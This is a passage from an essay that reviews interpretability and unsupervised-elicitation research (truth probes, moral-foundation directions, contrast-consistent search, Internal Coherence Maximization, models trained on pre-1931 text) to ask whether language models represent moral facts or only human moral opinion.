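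The other sets have a similar limitation. The researchers asked Gemini for empirical truths that were basic, widely known and uncontroversial. So the true statements in each set are also generally accepted, at least by people who know the subject. A direction for "generally accepted" would transfer between the five sets about as well as a direction for "true".

The statement that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor is correct only according to a novel, yet probes transfer well between fictional and empirical truth. The shared direction therefore cannot simply mark statements that match the world. It may mark statements that meet whatever standard the context sets, such as geography, arithmetic, Tolkien's plot or a society's morality. If so, "This is wrong" could count as correct because it fits a society's morality, just as the statement about Frodo fits the novel.

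A realist can point out that the direction also covers logical and empirical truths, which nobody invented, and that moral truths might belong with these. But because the direction covers both truths people invented and truths they didn't, we would expect it to transfer well to ethics whichever kind moral truths are.

### When a representation counts as a belief

Some philosophers have asked what a representation must do, besides separating true statements from false ones, to resemble a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

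| Condition | What it requires | What it might mean for a moral claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know | "Burning a cat for fun is wrong" comes out as true |
| Coherence | It respects logic and does not depend on wording | "Burning a cat for fun is not wrong" comes out as false |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding it works across subjects | A direction found with examples of theft also works for broken promises, and for geography |
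| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to output | Changing the representation changes the model's verdicts and advice |

Each condition excludes representations that could satisfy the others. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that other researchers had selected for accuracy alone. When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes failed the coherence condition.

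Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained probes on a model's main stream of activations and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which satisfies the use condition. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays in a system.

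Accuracy is the hardest condition to apply to morality. To measure it, Herrmann and Levinstein require claims whose truth is already well settled, which they say excludes much of philosophy, including the sentence "humans have free will". They also warn that on any usable set of claims, truth will coincide with other properties, such as being "true and believed by most Westerners".

We could start with moral claims that almost nobody disputes. Herrmann and Levinstein compare judging a model's accuracy to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we begin with obvious matters such as whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. In ethics, the obvious matters might include whether torture for fun is wrong. Realists and relativists could agree on these labels, and a model that got them wrong would hardly have moral beliefs worth measuring. But a representation of common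 opinion would also get them right. With factual claims, we could distinguish a representation of truth from one of common opinion by adding popular misconceptions, such as a common mistake about which country a city is in.

We could also score conditional claims. "If only happiness matters, it is wrong to keep a promise that makes everyone miserable" is true whichever moral theory is correct. But if a model got every such claim right, that would show only that it can apply moral theories. To conclude that keeping the promise really is wrong, we would also need the premise that only happiness matters, and we don't know how to score claims of that kind.

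The reason for requiring accuracy also seems weaker in ethics. Herrmann and Levinstein want true beliefs to help explain why a model performs well. Knowing where Paris is helps a model predict the text of travel guides, because the people who write them mostly know it too and because mistakes about it have consequences. To predict moral writing, a model may need only true beliefs about what people think is wrong, unless moral facts have effects of their own, as Railton holds.

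Coherence looks more promising, because we can test it without knowing the right answers. It can even distinguish a representation from majority opinion, since the majority's views can contradict each other. Suppose three people consider whether it is wrong to make animals suffer for pleasure and whether eating meat does this.

| | Wrong to make animals suffer for pleasure | Eating meat does this | Both claims |
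|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Second person | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Third person | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts each claim separately and rejects the two together. A coherent representation therefore has to differ from the majority view somewhere. It could reject either claim or accept that eating meat is wrong, and logic does not determine which. A model that made common opinion consistent in any of these ways would satisfy the condition.

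### Which moral concern is at stake

Other researchers have looked for the concepts people use in moral judgement. Two studies rely on Moral Foundations Theory, the view that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns. The usual list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models from four families, half of them plain text predictors and half trained further as assistants. They wrote or adapted about 200 short scenarios for each of the five foundations, and a further set about breaches of social convention as a control. They then computed a direction for each foundation:

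v = (average activation for the foundation's scenarios) − (average activation for the comparison scenarios)

To test whether these directions also worked outside the scenarios, the researchers used them to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They measured how far each foundation's posts lay from the social-norm baseline, in standard deviations. In the seven models trained only to predict text, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed a significant difference, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71. Learning to predict text is therefore enough to produce these distinctions, though further training strengthened some and weakened others. Even the largest difference leaves a great deal of overlap. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a post with the relevant label would score higher than one from the baseline about 69 per cent of the time.

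Yu and colleagues also showed that the directions affect behaviour. Adding a foundation's direction to a model's activations made the model agree more with that foundation's items on a standard moral questionnaire, and subtracting it made the model agree less. The response was close to linear in 68 of 70 combinations. They got similar effects from smaller features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a few components from a large learned set. The care foundation, for example, divided into features for physical suffering and for emotional distress.

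The human labels and steering results are good evidence that models distinguish moral concerns and use the distinctions. But the labels record only which concern a post expresses, not whether the post is right. Steering along a direction in a model's activations can increase its regard for authority as easily as reduce it, and the direction doesn't indicate how much regard is correct.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes, one for each moral foundation (including liberty), on three OLMo models. Each probe had to separate sentences that involve its foundation from neutral sentences on the same topic, with 32 pairs for training and 8 for testing. The probes were nearly perfect, but with so few test sentences, even a perfect score is weak evidence. The study is mainly about how the directions the six probes found relate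 to one another.

The six directions would have an average cosine similarity close to 1 if the model had only a single detector for moral content, and close to 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated. In the smallest model, the average was 0.26 at a representative layer, so the directions were distinct but had something in common. As a control, Reblitz-Richardson built six probes in the same way for non-moral properties, such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment, and their average similarity was only 0.013.

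The control shows that the common part does not come simply from comparing any marked sentences with neutral ones. But moral sentences tend to be emotional, and the study did not include emotional but non-moral sentences built in the same way, so the common part may partly reflect emotion.

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The directions did not show this pattern. Care and sanctity often appeared together, perhaps because people write about both in terms of protection. Reblitz-Richardson thinks the structure reflects the statistics of the training text. The result counts only weakly against the theory, because six foundations can form two groups of three in ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a one-in-ten chance of arising by luck.

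The structure a model learns from the statistics of text may not match the structure of moral facts, or even of human moral psychology. If writers regularly use similar language for harming people and damaging sacred things, the model will place the two close together in its activations, whether or not they are wrong for similar reasons.

The study also covers dilemmas, such as that of a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more of agony. Probes trained to separate such texts from neutral ones learned directions that drew about equally on the two foundations in conflict, though together these accounted for only about 12 per cent of each direction. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model represents the conflict rather than a settled judgement. That may be right, but a probe can separate dilemmas from neutral text without detecting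 a verdict, even if the model has reached one.

### Morality, manners and the word "morally"

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied the parts of a model that produce a judgement of an act, which is a different task from identifying the concern at stake. They begin with a problem that affects most earlier searches. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, calls for a judgement of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally", so a component that changes the model's answer could be responding to any of these.

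To separate them, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, with one phrase better than the other by some standard. In a moral pair, someone might comfort or mock a crying child. Other normative pairs involve prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. In descriptive pairs, one thing or situation is better than another, but nobody's conduct is judged. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed: 80 moral, 107 other normative and 40 descriptive. Each pair appeared both with and without the word "morally" at the end. The researchers also wrote down their hypotheses, and how they would interpret each outcome, before testing any model on the new pairs.

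In each of 14 models, they had already used a different set of moral pairs to find the ten attention heads that did most to change moral answers. The method was to copy a head's output from one version of a pair into the other and see how far the answer moved. They then measured what share of the total effect of all heads these ten carried on the new pairs:

ratio = (share on moral pairs) / (share on other normative pairs)

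The ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it, whereas it would be well above 1 if the heads were specifically moral. The heads the model uses to judge a theft therefore contribute about as much when it judges a rude remark or a risky shortcut. Without "morally", they also contributed the same share on descriptive pairs in which something good or bad simply happens to a person.

The models do rely on these heads. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten randomly chosen heads. The sparse features that the researchers had found with moral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally". This shows that features can easily be mislabelled as moral, though the result does not apply directly to the features Yu and colleagues found, which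 they identified by comparison with breaches of convention.

The models could still tell the kinds of judgement apart. When asked which standard a pair involved, they gave the annotators' answer the highest probability for 81 to 92 per cent of prompts. In eight models, the researchers removed or exchanged the direction that carries this information. In seven, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2 to 11 per cent, and other preferences fell by less or not at all.

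These results make it unlikely that the models studied have a separate moral faculty that could be detecting moral facts. This may encourage someone who thinks morality is a matter of convention, since the same heads handle etiquette, which is conventional on almost any view. But the heads also handle the quality of evidence, and few people think that only convention makes an argument bad. A realist can say that a model, like a person, has one general ability to evaluate and applies it to different kinds of standards. The results therefore don't settle whether there are moral facts.

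### Scoring a probe on divergent cases

None of these studies tested a probe on acts that people misjudge, although that would be the most direct test of whether a model represents moral facts or only what people judge to be right. We could train a probe on acts whose moral status nobody disputes, then apply it to the misjudged ones. If its classifications matched popular opinion, it would have learned to detect opinion, whereas correct classifications would mean it had learned something closer to the moral facts.

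The test cases are hard to label. We can include the slaughter of a pig as an act that people wrongly accept only if we already believe it is wrong. Someone who thinks it is permissible would give it the opposite label and draw the opposite conclusion from the same probe. Writing the answer into the prompt, as Steele and colleagues did with the colour of a cup, would only give the model one more opinion to process. Asking a panel of ethicists would replace popular opinion with expert opinion. A moral theory can supply labels without polling anyone, but then the probe's score measures agreement with the theory.

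We can still learn something by labelling the same cases under several theories. Take one theory on which an act is wrong if it fails to produce the most happiness, and another on which an act is wrong if it breaks certain rules, such as those against killing and deceiving. Each theory either condemns an act or does not, and so does majority opinion. When the three don't all agree, exactly one of them stands alone. Suppose we train a probe on cases where all three agree and test it on 300 others, with invented results:

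| Test cases | Agreement with opinion | With the happiness theory | With the rule theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 where the happiness theory stands alone | 85 | 15 | 85 |
| 100 where the rule theory stands alone | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 100 where opinion stands alone | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| All 300 | 240 (80%) | 120 (40%) | 130 (43%) |

We can tell that this probe follows opinion without deciding which theory is true. The third row is the most informative because the two theories agree there, but most people disagree with them. The treatment of farm animals might provide real cases, since some people who care only about total happiness and some who believe in animal rights both condemn practices that most people accept.

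If the probe had matched the theories in, say, 80 of those 100 cases, we could conclude that it had not simply learned majority opinion, but not yet that it had found moral facts. It might have learned the opinions of philosophers, who write a great deal about such cases, or it might apply widely shared principles more consistently than most people do. Still, a realist who accepts either theory would have some reason to trust the probe on cases of that kind, whichever of the two is correct.

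Training a separate probe on each theory's labels would be less useful. A capable model has been trained on the writing of many utilitarians and many of their critics, so probes could probably recover the verdicts of both, as well as the results of an opinion poll. We would learn more by testing which labels a probe follows when its training favours none of them, and which of the resulting directions changes the model's own answers. Researchers could also erase all the linear information about majority opinion. If the model's answers still followed one of the theories, those answers would not depend on the erased information.

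A fair test would also have to control for difficulty. Poulis and colleagues found that directions for truth are reliable mainly when a model only has to recall a fact, and fail when it has to compute and store intermediate results. Whether to tell a jury the truth is an easy case, but many cases where opinion and the theories diverge require comparing several people's interests. A probe might fail on these because they are complicated rather than because it follows opinion. So the test should include equally complicated cases where opinion and the theories agree.

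*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) already provides some suitable material. It starts from 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer changed the descriptions in up to three ways, while keeping the available actions and the main outcomes the same. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, so that the hostages became "your family".

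Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Explicit benefits usually swayed the models most. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, family and other close ties had the largest effect, at 12 points, followed by vivid suffering at 11 and explicit benefits at 8. The survey was small, but it shows that models and people can differ in what sways them as well as in their verdicts.

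Whether these shifts are mistakes depends on the moral theory. If everyone's interests count equally, a model makes an error when it changes its verdict because the hostages are relatives rather than strangers. If we owe more to our families, keeping the same verdict may be the error. Most theories would treat the victims' screams as irrelevant unless they reveal suffering that the first description left out. A probe's score on these dilemmas could therefore depend on which theory is used to grade it.

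Someone who is unsure which theory is right can combine the scores by weighting each one by its probability. With the figures in the table, a person who gives opinion a 50 per cent chance of being right about such cases, the happiness theory 30 per cent and the rule theory 20 per cent would expect the probe to be correct about 61 per cent of the time:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.43 ≈ 0.61

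Another person, whose probabilities are 20, 50 and 30 per cent, would expect 49 per cent from the same results.

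## Moral labels produced without human labels

The probes described so far all learned from labels, and in ethics the labels come from people or from a theory that somebody has chosen. Some researchers have tried to find a model's knowledge without labels. They hope that knowledge has a structure that nothing else in the model has. For example, someone who knows whether cats are mammals will accept either "cats are mammals" or its denial, but not both. If nothing else in the model has this structure, we could find the knowledge by searching for the structure. Such a search might even separate what is right from what people call right, if we applied it to moral claims.

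### Contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns and colleagues made an early and influential attempt in 2022, which they called contrast-consistent search. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record a model's activations on both texts and adjust them so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the first text a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, summed over all the questions:

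loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to one but still give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and 1 and 0 give zero. The formula contains no labels. But a probe with zero loss still has zero loss if we reverse all its answers, so Burns and colleagues had to use some labels at the end to decide which answer meant "true".

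Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking knowledge. For any property that a question either has or lacks, let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the first term zero, because the probabilities add up to one, and the second term zero, because one of them is always zero. In a moral version, the loss would be zero whether h marked the acts that are wrong, the acts that most people condemn, or the acts whose descriptions have an odd number of words.

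The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, or that a weighted sum of activations can express it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they gave film reviews to a language model called Chinchilla and tested whether probes could separate positive reviews from negative ones. The probes did this well until the researchers added "Banana" to half of the prompts at random and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy then fell to chance, and many probes instead separated the prompts perfectly by which word had been added.

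In another experiment, the prompt gave a fictional expert's randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes tracked the expert's opinion rather than the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe may have detected only whether the word in the opinion matched the word in the answer. A third experiment makes that explanation less likely. Its prompts included examples in which a character who dislikes capitalism gave wrong answers about any text that described a company. The character gave no answer about the final text, yet almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answer when that text was about a company. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

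Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble. Representing what various cultures and political groups believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be consistent too. People in a village that forbids work on Sundays will accept "it is wrong to work on Sunday" and reject its denial, whether or not the claim is true.

### Labels that predict one another

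A newer method searches for a whole set of labels that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* and called it Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It uses a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has had no further training as an assistant. ICM gives a set D of claims x₁, x₂, … with provisional labels y₁, y₂, … the score

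U(D) = α × [sum of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and their labels)] − (number of contradictions)

Each term in the sum measures how confidently the model predicts one label given all the others. The constant α sets the weight of this sum relative to the penalty for contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem correct. Without that penalty, the search can end with the same label on every claim, since identical labels are easy to predict.

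Even 20 claims can have more than a million sets of true-or-false labels, so ICM doesn't try them all. It proceeds as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in the light of the others.
4. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
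5. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by an amount d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T falls as the search continues.

A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being accepted when T is 10, but less than a 1 per cent chance when T is 1. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a mediocre set of labels.

ICM did much better than contrast-consistent search. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a Llama model trained on ICM's labels was right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 92.0 per cent for correct labels and 63.0 per cent for contrast-consistent search. ICM also outperformed human annotators at identifying which of two blog posts was by a man and which was by a woman. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the annotators.

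These results should encourage a realist, because they show that a search for coherence can produce answers that differ from what most people think. But in both cases the facts had left traces in the text. Writers have corrected many popular misconceptions, and an author's gender can affect their writing in ways readers miss. Harman and the realists disagree about whether moral facts leave any trace apart from people's judgements.

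A trace also has to be prominent for ICM to find it. Wen and colleagues made up a rule that the better of two poems is the one that mentions the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at applying it. If a model represented both what is wrong and what people condemn, ICM would presumably find whichever was more prominent.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of prominence in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used statements from a fact-checking website, each with one label for accuracy and another for political leaning. When they asked for accuracy, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The methods included contrast-consistent search and a relative of ICM that needs less compute, but not ICM itself.

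Canavan and colleagues also combined solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done. They wanted the methods to give the political claims middling scores, but the methods scored them about as confidently as the mathematics. A realist might object that some political claims are true, so a confident score need not be a mistake. Even so, we can't treat a confident score as a sign that the model has found a fact.

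### ICM on moral benchmarks

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. Their base models were two Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters), a Mistral model (7 billion) and an OLMo model (13 billion). They compared ICM's labels with the base models' direct answers and with the answers of chat models, which are trained further as assistants. Some chat models answered directly, some first read many human-labelled examples, and some had extra training on human labels.

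For one set of claims, Alizadeh and colleagues sampled 2,024 from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements. When asked directly, the smaller Llama base model did little better than chance and the larger one was right about 75 per cent of the time. ICM's labels were at least 81 per cent accurate for every model. They were more accurate than the chat models' answers, with or without examples, and ICM did at least as well as training on human labels.

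A second set came from the ETHICS benchmark, with 1,024 items for each of four types of moral reasoning. Models trained on human labels did better than ICM's labels alone, but models trained on ICM's labels did as well as those trained on human labels on most of the tasks.

| Part of ETHICS | Base model | Asked directly | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | Llama, 8 billion | 65% | 86% |
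| Everyday morality | Mistral, 7 billion | 67% | 96% |
| Duties and justice | Llama, 8 billion | about 58% | 80% |
| Duties and justice | Llama, 70 billion | under 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama, 8 billion | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama, 70 billion | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral, 7 billion | 49% | 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores for utilitarianism to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. But the utilitarianism items ask only which of two experiences is more pleasant. In one pair, a small brother either giggles during hide-and-seek or gets tired enough to nap. A model could fail to guess which one the annotators preferred and still be good at weighing consequences.

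ICM produced its answers without human labels, but those answers were scored against human labels. Norm Bank was released as a description of what participants thought, not as a standard of conduct. ETHICS used English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and discarded items on which they disagreed too much. If ICM had corrected a moral mistake that nearly all the annotators shared, its answer would have been scored as an error.

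The third set combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. Base models gave the wrong answer in 12.0 per cent of cases, chat models in 9.9 per cent and ICM in 4.1 per cent. All the models made fewer mistakes when a statement said that a group "should have" a right than when it said the group has it. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias. The difference may also mean that some mistakes were not moral ones. "Homeless people have the right to own property" can be a moral claim or a claim about the law in some country, and a model that calls it false may be describing how people treat the homeless.

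A search that used only the base models' own predictions recovered people's moral views in most cases, so the models' poor answers to direct questions were not due to ignorance of those views. The convergence hypothesis would predict this. The models may also have seen some of the labels during training, as ETHICS has been public since 2020. Wen and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for their own benchmarks, which they could not check because Llama's training text is not available.

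Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning. But the results fit equally well with a more modest explanation, that the models have learned which judgements tend to go together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of such methods and concludes that the supervision is already in the pretrained model. In ethics, this means that ICM needs no new human labels because the model was already trained on a vast number of human judgements.

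### Three judges

Coherence can be good evidence of truth, but only under certain conditions. Suppose again that three people are each right 80 per cent of the time, this time when answering yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If all three instead copy their answers from the same newspaper, which is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 80 per cent of the time.

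| | Independent judges | Judges who copy one source |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 100% |
| Best guess at one judge's answer from the other two is correct | 68% | 100% |
| The majority is right | 89.6% | 80% |

The copied answers are more coherent than the independent ones but less often right. A method that searched for the most mutually predictable answers would choose the copied ones.

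If judges are independent, we can estimate how reliable they are without knowing any correct answers. Two judges who are each right with probability h will agree with probability h² + (1 − h)². If they agree 68 per cent of the time, h must be either 0.8 or 0.2, and we can settle on 0.8 if we can rule out that they are usually wrong. Judges who copy each other always agree, so anyone who assumed they were independent would conclude that they are always right or always wrong.

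Agreement is evidence of a common source, which may or may not be the fact in question. Travellers who describe the same mountain agree because they have all seen it, but preachers who condemn work on Sundays agree because they have read the same scripture. ICM cannot distinguish these cases, since in both a model can predict each statement from the rest.

A realist can point out that societies with little contact have independently come to condemn murder and theft. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement among preachers of one religion, because the societies did not copy one another. But their judgments may still share a source, such as the needs of any group that has to live together, or the evolutionary influences that Street describes. A realist would need a further argument that this source makes the acts wrong.

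### Correcting practice by its own standards

The most hopeful case for coherence is that people often hold conflicting moral views and can improve them by removing the conflict. This doesn't require people to be independent or mostly right. Suppose a society believes that nobody should suffer for another person's crime, but bars the children of convicts from its schools. Its members may know all the relevant circumstances but never have compared the two views. A model that pointed out the conflict could correct their practice by their own standards.

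We can compare our general principles with our judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure until they fit together. The philosopher John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium, and many philosophers think moral reasoning should work this way. Qiu and colleagues suggest that searching for coherent labels is a formal version of this process.

ICM might make such a correction when one label conflicts with the rest. Suppose that 19 labels classify making people suffer for a relative's crime as wrong, while a twentieth classifies barring convicts' children from school as acceptable. If the model gives the twentieth label a probability of 5 per cent given the others, that label contributes ln 0.05 = −3.0 to the sum. The reversed label would contribute ln 0.95 = −0.05, so the search will probably reverse it. But the search would also probably reverse the twentieth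 label if the other 19 expressed a prejudice and the twentieth was a reformer's justified objection.

Checking answers for coherence can sometimes reveal errors that judging each answer directly misses. Qiu and colleagues had a small model assess solutions to hard mathematics problems, some of which GPT-5 had deliberately made wrong but convincing. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it scored them one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher when it assessed how well solutions to about five related problems fitted together. Qiu and colleagues explain that a false argument has to leave out true statements that would expose it, so it fits badly with other work on the same topic.

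*The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (Zgliczyński-Cuber, 2025) proposes that a suitably designed AI system could study the ethics of many cultures and periods and find "moral meta-patterns" that people have missed. Such a pattern would have to hold across cultures, be internally consistent, give coherent judgements about new cases and remain stable over time. One part of the system would propose patterns, and another would test them and send back criticisms. The proposal is purely theoretical, but it includes a test of whether systems with different designs and training data arrive at the same patterns. Agreement would be good evidence for the patterns if the systems were largely independent of each other, but systems trained on much of the same text could agree because of that shared text.

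### Rival codes that are each coherent

The usual objection is that several incompatible moral codes may each be coherent. Qiu and colleagues consider a version of it, that a search for coherence might end in a conspiracy theory. They reply that the pretrained model prevents this, because a conspiracy theory conflicts with much of its training data and so gets a low score. They add that incoherence with new observations has almost always exposed mistaken ideologies, such as the defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights.

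But the idea of universal human rights is a moral judgement, and people could remove the conflict by rejecting it. Many defenders of slavery did this, denying that enslaved people had the same rights as others. Either revision produces a consistent view, and ICM would select the one to which the model assigns the higher probability. For a model trained on present-day text, that will be the rejection of slavery, because most people who write about slavery today condemn it. Qiu and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether the knowledge in a pretrained model is enough to pick out a single equilibrium.

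The paper's main theorem has a similar limitation when applied to ethics. According to the theorem, a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model used to measure coherence is as close as possible to the data-generating distribution. Accuracy here means agreement with answers drawn from that same distribution. For arithmetic, these answers will mostly be correct, but for moral questions they are whatever people tend to say.

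Qiu and colleagues use an example about sauces to show that the most coherent answers need not be the most popular. Suppose 30 per cent of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70 per cent divide equally between mustard and some other sauce on their burgers, and equally between ketchup and some other sauce on their chips, with no connection between the two choices. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips each have 35 per cent support, so each is more popular than mayonnaise. But only 17.5 per cent of people choose both, compared with 30 per cent who choose mayonnaise on both, so mayonnaise is the most coherent choice. In the same way, a search for coherence might favour the moral code of a united minority, whether or not it is right, over more popular views that people hold in many different combinations.

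In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) provide direct evidence that one model can produce several coherent sets of opinions, depending on whose view the prompt requests. They used ICM to label survey questions as people from each of 13 countries would answer them, and as American Democrats, Republicans and independents would. A chat model then read the labelled questions and predicted each group's answers to new ones. It was right 71.7 per cent of the time for the countries and 81.9 per cent for the American political groups, compared with 71.2 and 81.0 per cent when it was given real survey answers instead of ICM's labels. The questions included political issues on which the groups disagree, but not all of them were moral.

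When Mahbub and colleagues made the labels less coherent without changing their accuracy, the chat model's score fell by about eight points. They relate this result to reflective equilibrium, the view that a set of values is valid because its parts support one another. But their experiment scored the chat model on whether it predicted what a group thinks, and coherent examples could help with that even if the group's values were terrible.

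Coherent answers could also misrepresent the group. ICM did poorly on Nigerian opinion, perhaps because the model had read too little about it. Mahbub and colleagues fixed four labels using real Nigerian survey answers and repeated the search. The new labels were less coherent overall, but the chat model's accuracy rose by more than 30 points, to 70 per cent. We can tell that the more coherent labels were worse because we can check them against the survey, but we have no similar check for moral facts.

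Zgliczyński-Cuber concedes that incompatible patterns can fit the same moral data equally well. The proposal also leaves open whether a coherent pattern that an AI system found would exist independently of moral practice or only in what people have constructed.

A realist could still hope that rival moral codes are coherent only on a short list of questions. A code that looks consistent in a survey might conflict with facts about psychology, or with its supporters' views on matters the survey left out, so fewer codes might remain coherent as the list grew. Qiu and colleagues propose something similar for the future, in which a model would reason at length about everything in its training data and look for the beliefs that explain it most coherently. If this search left only one moral code, that would be an important discovery about human moral thought, but a realist would still need a reason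 to think the code was true.

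## Models trained only on old text

The searches for coherent labels all used models trained on modern text, so any verdict that looked like moral insight could have come from present-day writers. A historical language model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, largely removes that possibility. Its training text comes from a society whose moral practice differed from ours, while any timeless moral facts were the same then as now.

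In the argument from equal likelihood, people's judgements depend on the natural features S of a case and on the culture C of the people judging. Training a model on old text changes C but not g, the function from natural features to wrongness. Nobody can change g and keep C fixed, so comparing an old model with a modern one is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether models represent moral facts or only people's judgements. If the models' verdicts tracked g regardless of what people thought, the two models would agree about the same act. If the verdicts track practice, the models will disagree wherever practice has changed.

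The design assumes that moral facts do not change with the date. Most of us spontaneously judge that slavery was wrong in antiquity too, though an essay in the magazine The Philosopher observes that we seem to lack a sound justification for this kind of judgement. The circumstances of an act can change, as they did for loans to needy borrowers, so two models may give different verdicts without disagreeing about g.

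### The models and what they read

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation.

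The twin differs from talkie in more than the date of its text. Software transcribed the old pages, and the transcription errors make them harder to learn from. In one test, training on raw software transcriptions gave only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 per cent of it from books in Harvard's library. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with several cutoff dates. It explains that asking a modern model to play someone from the past is not enough, because a trained model cannot forget and no prompt fully removes its knowledge of later events. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three much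 smaller models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Latest intended date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English | End of 1930 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 13 billion | Modern web text | None |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, English | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | From 1913 to 1946 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens, Polish | 1918 |

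### Modern text that gets in anyway

Text from after the cutoff can get into a model's training data, which researchers call leakage. This can happen because library catalogues contain wrong dates and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

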